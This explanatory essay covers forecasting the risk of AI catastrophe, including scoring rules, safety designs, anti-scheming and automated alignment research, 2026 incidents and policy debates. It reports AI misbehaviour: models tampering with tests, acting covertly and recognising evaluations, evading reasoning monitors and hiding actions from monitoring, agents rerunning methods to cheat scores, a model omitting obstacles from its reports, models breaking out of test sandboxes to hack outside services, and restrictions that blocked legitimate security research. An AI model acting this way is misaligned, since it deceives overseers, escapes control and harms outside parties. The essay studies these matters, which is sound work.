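The proof does not give forecasters a way to find the correct estimate if they don't know how people will respond. One method is to make a prediction, see the result, update the prediction to match, and repeat. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which this process settles on a prediction that stays accurate after people have reacted to it. In the example, a forecaster who starts at 30% would publish 30%, 6%, 25.2%, 9.8%, 22.1% and so on, approaching 16.7% as each error is a fifth smaller than the last. If each percentage point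 in the estimate changed the risk by more than a point, her estimates would swing further and further from the correct value. She could not use this method for a catastrophe, because she can't observe the risk after each announcement.

A correct public forecast may not exist if people's response changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose the government acts only when the published estimate is at least 10%, and that the risk is 2% if it acts and 30% if it does not. Then any estimate of 10% or more is too high, and any estimate below 10% is too low. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that correct public predictions can fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the predictions use only a very narrow class of data.

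*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their predictions partly at random. In the example, a forecaster could publish 9.9% two times out of seven and 10% the other five times. The risk would be 30% when she published 9.9% and 2% when she published 10%, so both her forecasts and the actual risk would average about 10%. This could work for a hospital predicting thousands of patients' illnesses, but not for a single forecast about humanity's future, which would be wrong whichever number she published.

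Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. They think forecasts of early success in AI may similarly speed up its development by attracting money and talent. A forecast that a rival country is about to build advanced AI could plausibly help start a race in the same way.

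When a forecast can affect the outcome, several different forecasts may each be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if the newspaper published them, so accuracy gives no reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

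### Scoring and honesty

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Under the Brier score, a forecaster whose estimate *p* leads to a risk of *R* expects a penalty of

*R*(1 − *R*) + (*p* − *R*)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true risk. Normally a forecaster can affect only the second term, so honesty is best. If her forecast changes the risk, she can also reduce the first term by making the outcome more predictable. Here are the results when the risk is 30% − 0.8*p*:

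| Published estimate | Resulting risk | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 6% | 25.2% | 0.225 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.139 |
| 26.9% | 8.5% | 0.112 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.114 |
| 37.5% | 0% | 0.141 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 26.9%, more than three times the resulting risk. Exaggerating makes her forecast less accurate, but it also makes catastrophe so much less likely that her expected score still improves. With the logarithmic score, she also does best by exaggerating in this example, publishing about 26%.

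Exaggeration happens to make the world safer in this case, but the same incentive can cause harm in others. In the bank example, a forecaster earns the same expected Brier score for an honest forecast of 10% as for one of 90%, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second almost ruins it. Oesterheld and colleagues' formula implies that the forecaster would score even better by announcing that a bank run is certain, which would make one about 95% likely.

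Choosing another proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only forecast that would come true does not have the best expected score. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to one that would come true, if the forecast's effect on the outcome is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

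Scores matter less if forecasters care about the outcome itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts with a stake in the decision their forecasts will inform. Everyone has a stake in avoiding extinction that is larger than any prize. In the example, a forecaster who cared only about preventing catastrophe would publish 37.5%, because that forecast would reduce the risk to zero. A forecaster who worried more about excessive regulation would have a reason to publish a low number.

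There is no evidence here that AI forecasters do this, and the strategy would be hard to keep up. The example assumes that people take published estimates at face value. If they suspected that experts were choosing numbers for effect, they would respond less, even to honest warnings.

Readers can also easily mistake an honest warning for an exaggeration. A forecaster who publishes a 30% risk of catastrophe may mean the risk if nobody takes precautions. If people do take them and no catastrophe follows, her warning may have helped to prevent one, but she will get the same score as if there had never been any danger.

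### Forecasting each choice separately

That forecaster would have done better to say which choice her 30% assumed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting the outcome of each possible choice separately. It cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. If the risk is 2% when a government acts and 30% when it does not, and the government acts only when the published risk is at least 10%, no single estimate is correct. But a forecast that gives both figures, and the choice each one assumes, is correct whatever the government does.

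Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast conditional on a choice does not change what it predicts if it affects the outcome only through that choice and nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome. The second condition also prevents confusion between evidential and causal estimates. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI. A frightening forecast might lead to a new law, but it might also persuade researchers to change jobs or make companies more cautious, so a forecast conditional only on the law would still change what it predicts.

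Scoring remains a problem because only the chosen option is ever tested. Suppose a government is choosing between plan A, which has a 50% chance of failing, and plan B, which has a 97% chance. If a forecaster reports these odds honestly, the government will choose plan A, and she will receive a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not the plan fails. If she instead claims that plan A has a 99% chance of failing, the government will choose plan B. Her forecast for plan B is accurate, so she expects a penalty of only about 0.03, and nobody will discover her lie about plan A because it is never tried.

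One solution is for the government to choose at random some of the time and give extra weight to forecasters' scores when it picks an option it was unlikely to pick. Done correctly, this gives forecasters the same reason to be honest about every option. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the government would then sometimes have to choose an option it expects to be worse. The paper proposes having experts forecast a proxy instead, so the government can always take the option that looks best.

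Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding forecasters partly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The forecaster in the example would then lose by steering the government towards plan B. When the risk is extinction, forecasters already share the decision-maker's interest in survival, so they have little reason to steer a government towards disaster to improve their score. But they may disagree with the government about how much wealth or freedom to give up for a small reduction in risk, which would give them a reason to bias their estimates of the risk under the choice they dislike.

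## Which design choices could change the outcome

A forecaster who gives a separate estimate for each choice first has to decide which choices to ask about. A design choice is a developer's decision about how to build, train, limit or release an AI system, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. A hospital that lets the model read its scans is making a choice about use, and a parliament that forbids this is making a law. Release timing is a borderline case, because launching a finished model in May or in October does not change the model. It counts as a design choice here only when developers decide which capabilities to build and release first, since that order affects which other systems exist when a dangerous one arrives.

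A design choice matters to a long-run forecast only if developers could still choose either option, the choice is likely to persist in later, more capable systems, and it affects the outcome. Suppose a training method would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4% if the developers of the first truly dangerous systems used it. (Both figures have to be causal estimates, in the sense of the last section.) Adopting the method today might raise the chance that those developers will use it from 20% to 45%. That 25-point increase, multiplied by the 6-point reduction in risk, would lower the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points. If those developers would drop the method anyway, adopting it today doesn't change the risk, however well it works on current models.

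### Systems that predict and systems that act

AI companies increasingly build agents, which plan and act to reach a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without goals of its own. The paper describes an agent as combining intelligence, the ability to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The proposed design would keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and remove the preferences. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

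"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes building an AI without goals, called Scientist AI. The argument is that staying switched on and gaining power help a system achieve almost any goal (instrumental convergence), so a system without goals would have no reason to seek either. It could still help scientists choose experiments and check what other AI agents propose to do. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the patch if the estimate were too high.

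*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might keep an AI system from acquiring goals. Developers would first relabel most text as a record of who said what, so that "X" becomes "this author wrote X". The system would have to estimate separately whether X is true, and would therefore learn to explain what people write without imitating it. Developers would also train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone acts on a prediction. Proper scoring rules can give human forecasters an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, but this training would remove that incentive because such forecasts would earn no extra reward.

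They also prove a limit on the chance that training goes wrong:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The case for a small *R* is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, and the case for a small *C* is that nothing in training rewards such coordination. Each argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends on both.

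A user could make even a perfectly harmless predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a simple program carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that technical measures would need support from laws and treaties. The later proof does not cover misuse or agents that people build around the predictor, and it requires text to be relabelled without supplying an algorithm for doing so. A predictor that checks an agent must also be at least as capable as the agent, so developers would have to keep improving both. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The choice is still open and could make a large difference, but it is doubtful that developers would keep to it.

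### Fixed objectives and uncertain ones

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would keep agents but change what they aim for. Any objective a developer writes down will leave out things people care about, and a capable agent may sacrifice those things to achieve the objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, remain uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

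*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a machine has a reason to let people switch it off if it is uncertain about what they want. Suppose the machine has a plan with a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing her 10 points, and she knows which it would do.

| What the system does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
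| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the owner approve the plan or switch it off | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

A system that aims to benefit its owner will let her decide whether to carry out a plan. If the system instead has a fixed objective that assigns the plan 10 points, it gains nothing by asking her and loses those points if she refuses.

The advantage disappears if the system becomes certain, or if it rates the owner's judgment as poor. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, asking her is worth 7 − 10*e*, which is less than 4 once *e* exceeds 30%. A system that has confidently learned the wrong preferences would therefore stop deferring to people when they most need to correct it. Developers would have to get the method of learning preferences right, which may be as hard as writing down the preferences themselves.

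### Rewards and written reasoning

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a model can score well on a programming task by tampering with the tests, training may strengthen tampering. Choosing tasks and scores that do not reward such behaviour is a less ambitious change than building a new kind of AI, and it is easier to test. Anthropic could find no single root cause for incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. But it found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across successive released models, and it hypothesises that changes to its training environments caused the decline.

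Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. If training also grades the reasoning, a model could learn to produce innocent-looking text while behaving as before, so there is a case for leaving it ungraded. But developers can easily grade it by accident. OpenAI disclosed on 7 May 2026 that it had done this with several released models, according to the community post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI saw no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor.

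Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that this model is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. If models are becoming harder to monitor for reasons other than grading, developers could leave the reasoning ungraded and still become unable to tell what their models are doing.

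### Pace and order

A developer can also hold back a dangerous capability until defences against it exist. For example, it could give a model that finds security flaws to the maintainers of important software before releasing it to everyone else. Supporters of a slower pace argue that it leaves more time to test systems and, as LEAP's forecasters noted, to adapt to them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, the order of development could matter even more.

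Attackers and defenders often need the same skill, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cybersecurity requests for GPT-6.2 Astra, it acknowledged also restricting some legitimate research. Also, if only one developer slows down, the only effect may be that another builds the dangerous system first.

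### Evidence that training changes behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two models a written set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

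However, the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when a model's reasoning identifies a test.

A larger experiment followed in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct other models. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

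share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one of them.

The agents tried 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best scores were each the highest of roughly 150.

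The fixes may also have weakened other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance.

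The team then tested a situation closer to the one that worries people, in which a weaker AI has to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best model it produced needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already used an automated agent to reduce flattery, political bias and susceptibility to some attempts to get round a model's rules.

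Developers report large changes in their leading models too. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

### From test results to long-run outcomes

These results are good evidence that design choices affect behaviour. But a design change justifies a lower estimate of the risk of catastrophe only if its effect holds outside tests, persists in later systems and prevents the particular behaviour that would cause a disaster. The studies provide much less evidence about these conditions.

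Developers' tests have missed serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that the company found only when its own staff used a model built for long tasks. Tests may also be getting less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, so thezvi argues that the two models' similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a model could recognise more tests without behaving differently in them.

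Improvements can also fail to last. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score for staying within its authorised target, but OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at staying within scope. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Even a lasting improvement might leave too many failures. At the anti-scheming study's final rate of 0.4%, a model that faced a million similar situations would act covertly about 4,000 times. Most of those actions might be trivial, but a rare one could lead to catastrophe. Correcting each model separately may not be enough either, because Anthropic finds that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Neither the anti-scheming study nor the ten-failure experiment estimated how much its methods would reduce the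 risk of catastrophe, and a thirtyfold drop in covert actions does not imply an equal drop in that risk.

### Decisions in 2026

The events of 2026 are better evidence that choices remain open. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security reports that the precautions significantly delayed research, and that the new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the models by an estimated 20%.

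Anthropic made a similar decision. It announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, disclosed further flaws found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards,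 but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before release and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for the ability to help improve AI systems.

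Incidents and test results prompted these decisions, and the companies did not justify them with forecasts for 2100. The pauses show that developers can stop when they have a strong enough reason, but the pauses lasted only days or weeks. The new monitoring and network restrictions are more likely than the pauses to affect later systems, if the companies keep paying for them.

### How much designers decide

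Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nearly all of these choices are too small to matter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding the goals that result. They expect a superintelligent AI to pursue aims nobody intended, whatever behaviour its makers rewarded, just as natural selection favoured people who had children but produced people who use contraception. A forecaster who agrees would give almost the same, very high probability of catastrophe for every version of present methods, and a much lower one only if people stopped building such systems.

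The ten-failure experiment counts slightly against this view, because its fixes worked on unseen tests and larger models. But most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems far more capable than the people who train them. They too would expect better behaviour in weak systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that the model determines the outcome, for nearly the opposite reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect people to adopt powerful AI slowly and to keep control of it through institutions, security and limits on what AI may do. An honest business and a fraudster can use the same persuasive email, so changing the model that writes it cannot reliably prevent the fraud. OpenAI's repairs in September fit this view, since many of them changed the model's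 surroundings rather than the model itself. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, because the models caused that harm during testing, before customers or the institutions around them could limit the models' use.

Others think competition will select the design. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies under competitive pressure will hand more and more control to AI agents, and that the agents best at spreading and gaining influence will displace more cautious ones. If so, a safe design also has to be competitive. And if a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, nearly every company has to adopt the safe design. If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of adopting it, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35%.

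OpenAI's behaviour only partly supports this view. The company accepted delays and higher costs, and according to Infobae it released a model that was less useful than its predecessor for permitted cybersecurity work. But it was competing closely with Anthropic, and Bloomberg reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Competition seems to shorten the time a company will hold back more than it deters the company from holding back at all.

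Timing makes all of these choices harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can most easily change a technology while it is new, when they know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

Forecasters can estimate the effect of a design choice with more confidence after it has shaped many systems, but by then there may be little chance that developers will reverse it. AI agents are already partway through this process. In February 2025, when Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative to such agents, companies were still turning towards general-purpose agents, and most of the evidence of danger came from theory and experiments. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised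 activity by its agents, which made it easier to argue for a different design, but the company was also selling agents to businesses around the world.

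## Whether such estimates should guide policy

Governments that wait for clear evidence of danger may find that AI has become too expensive to change, so people who want early restrictions often point to estimates of the probability of catastrophe instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no government should restrict AI on the basis of such estimates. They doubt the estimates are accurate, but they also argue from what a government owes the people it restricts.

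### Reasons that people can accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophe estimates with odds on the Kentucky Derby. Someone who offers odds on a horse doesn't have to explain them, because people are free not to bet. Nobody can opt out of a law, so officials who base one on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain that probability to the public. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

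1. A state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A probability provides such a reason only if the forecaster can show what it rests on.
3. Nobody can show an adequate basis for an estimate of extinction from AI, because forecasters have no comparable past cases, no trusted theory and no relevant track record.
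4. Governments should therefore not use these estimates to justify costly restrictions.

One of their examples is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Everyone would benefit if the ban prevented a disaster, but its harms would fall mainly on the people and companies that use open models, who could fairly ask for an explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers forecasting extinction, or to companies using the forecasts in their own decisions. Governments could still restrict AI for reasons other than these forecasts, such as incidents like those that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training in 2026.

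Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores or changes in the job market. Forecasters can build a relevant track record on such questions. Preparing for unemployment also asks less of people than stopping AI research, so a government needs less evidence to justify it. But these forecasts are useful only if the milestone matters for policy. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but thought the forecast nearly useless for policy because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

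### Objections and replies

Some readers object that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because they don't want governments to do nothing. They favour policies that suit a range of possible risks and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. One reader asks whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. The question matters because a policy that works well when the risk is low can be far too weak when it is high. Paying experts to test AI systems, for example, would be useful in almost any future, but it would probably not be enough if the risk were 20%.

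Another objection is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk by refusing to name a number. If it rejects a measure as too expensive for the protection it offers, it is acting as though the risk were below a certain level, even if no official has calculated that level. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that inaction may reflect a standard of proof rather than a low estimate of the risk. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit. Similarly, a government might suspect that a restriction is worthwhile but decline to impose it because it can't justify doing so to the public. This position is coherent, but a government that followed it would leave some real dangers unaddressed, just as juries acquit some guilty people.

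Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately discuss only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. In their view, the people using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom carry the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine low estimates just as closely if someone used those to argue for restrictions.

Whether this is fair depends on what kind of activity AI development is. Governments let people publish books without first proving them harmless, but they make drug companies show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Someone who thinks powerful AI is more like a drug would put the burden of proof on its developers. The people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk, so they too could demand reasons they can accept.

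Molly Hickman, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, values explicit numbers because they make it possible to hold people accountable. Two officials can both call a risk "very unlikely" when one means 5% and the other means one in a million, and nobody can later show that either was wrong. If they state numbers, others can see who is repeatedly surprised. Friedman (2019) makes a similar case about foreign policy in *War and Chance*. He finds that officials often try to avoid assessing uncertainty and make worse decisions as a result.

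This kind of accountability is much weaker for estimates of extinction by 2100, which nobody can score in time. Numbers can also mislead people who have no sense of scale. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But Khan's example also supports Hickman, because if she had only said she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how differently she used the word.

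### How precise an estimate has to be

A government deciding on a safety measure may not need to know the exact risk. It needs to know whether the risk is high enough for the measure to be worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *c* the measure's cost. On average, the measure pays for itself if

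*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that a measure costing 1 unit would remove a fifth of the risk. The break-even probability is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. If the measure cost only 0.1 units, the break-even probability would be 0.05%. Here is how the measure looks to different participants in the XPT, going by their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100:

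| Estimate | Probability | Expected benefit in units | Worth 1 unit? | Worth 0.1 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 25th percentile | Close to 0% | Close to 0 | No | Unclear |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.76 | No | Yes |
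| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Unreliable estimates are a problem only if the range of plausible values includes the threshold. When the measure costs 1 unit, the threshold lies between the two medians, and each group is also divided, so the government has to decide whom to believe. When it costs 0.1 units, both medians are above the threshold, and the superforecasters' median could be seven times too high without changing the decision. A measure that cost 100 units would be justified only by a risk of more than 50%, and no estimate in the table is that high.

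These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what the measure would do, and small changes in that assumption have large effects. If the 1-unit measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 10%. If it made catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no estimate of the risk would justify it, and a higher estimate would be a stronger reason to reject it. Someone who sees a 60% chance that the measure cuts the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance that it raises it by a fifth should expect an average cut of 4%, which makes the threshold 2.5%. A government could therefore learn more from studying the measure's effects than from another survey about extinction. (It would also have to check that the estimates of risk don't already assume the measure.)

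### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The same formula produces strange results when the stakes are very large. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might have lived, which could be an astronomical number. If the loss in the example were a billion units instead of a thousand, the measure would be justified at a risk as low as one in 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any drawback of believing.

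This kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. A pause in AI development might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, for instance by delaying a defence against a future pandemic. With astronomical stakes, the decision would depend on which of the two tiny probabilities was larger, which nobody could determine.

But the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities or future generations. The XPT medians are about one in 33 for experts and one in 263 for superforecasters. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, those probabilities amount to about 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they work so hard to argue that the estimates have no sound basis. The comparison with Pascal's wager is a good reply to someone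 who would base policy on a one-in-a-billion chance, but it doesn't show that the actual risk is anywhere near that small.

### Policies that do well in many futures

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, and another thought that three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody at the time could have known which of them to believe. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use this story to explain why long-term planners should stop looking for the right forecast and look for policies that do reasonably well in many possible futures. They developed their method, robust decision-making, for what they call deep uncertainty. This is when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use or how to value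 the outcomes. It works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts ask the people involved what actions they could take, what they can't control, how they would judge success, and how all these things might be related.
2. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines one policy with one possible future.
3. The analysts calculate the policy's regret in each scenario, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that future.
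4. They look for a policy whose regret is small across many futures and many views of success, then have the computer search for futures in which it fails.
5. They improve the policy and repeat the search. At the end, they describe the futures in which it would still do badly, so that officials know what they are betting on.

A small invented example shows how this can help people who disagree about AI. A catastrophe again costs 1,000 units. Restricting AI now costs 20 units and removes 80% of the risk. Monitoring AI costs 1 unit and removes 20% of the risk. If the risk is really 10%, monitoring reveals this, and the government then spends another 20 units on restrictions. Because it acts late, monitoring and restrictions together remove only 70%. The table gives each policy's total expected cost, with its regret in brackets:

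| Policy | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 (0) | 10 (1) | 100 (60) |
| Restrict now | 20 (19.9) | 22 (13) | 40 (0) |
| Monitor, then restrict if necessary | 1.1 (1) | 9 (0) | 51 (11) |

Monitoring is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but its largest regret is 11, compared with 19.9 for restricting now and 60 for doing nothing. People can also support it without agreeing about the risk. If the risk were either 0.01% or 10%, monitoring would be the best choice for anyone who thought the chance of it being 10% was between about 2% and 63%.

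Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how far the probabilities would have to change to reverse the conclusion. They tried their method on sustainable development, using a simple computer model of the world economy and environment. Policies that followed a fixed course did poorly in some futures. The most promising policy set ten-year environmental targets and was adjusted every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe a similar "safety valve" for climate policy, which would ensure that emissions fall while limiting the cost.

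Robust decision-making still requires judging what is likely, because someone has to decide which futures to include. If analysts dropped the 10% column from the example, doing nothing would be about as good as monitoring. If they added a future with a 50% risk, restricting now would have the smallest maximum regret. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the largest regret can give too much weight to improbable disasters, and they don't apply the rule mechanically. The result also depends on how much a government loses by waiting. If late restrictions and monitoring removed less than about 61% of the risk in the dangerous future, restricting now would have the smaller maximum regret.

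### Preparing for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend a less mathematical approach, in which governments plan for advanced AI the way defence planners plan for possible wars. Defence planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a conflict over Taiwan before they prepare for one. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, then work out how to respond. For AI, the scenarios could include human-level systems arriving within a few years, arriving around 2050, or depending on methods nobody has invented yet.

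Officials can sort policies by how many scenarios they suit. Sarma and colleagues think governments should invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination, regardless of when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Other policies make sense only if a particular assumption holds. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense if advanced AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense if it arrives late.

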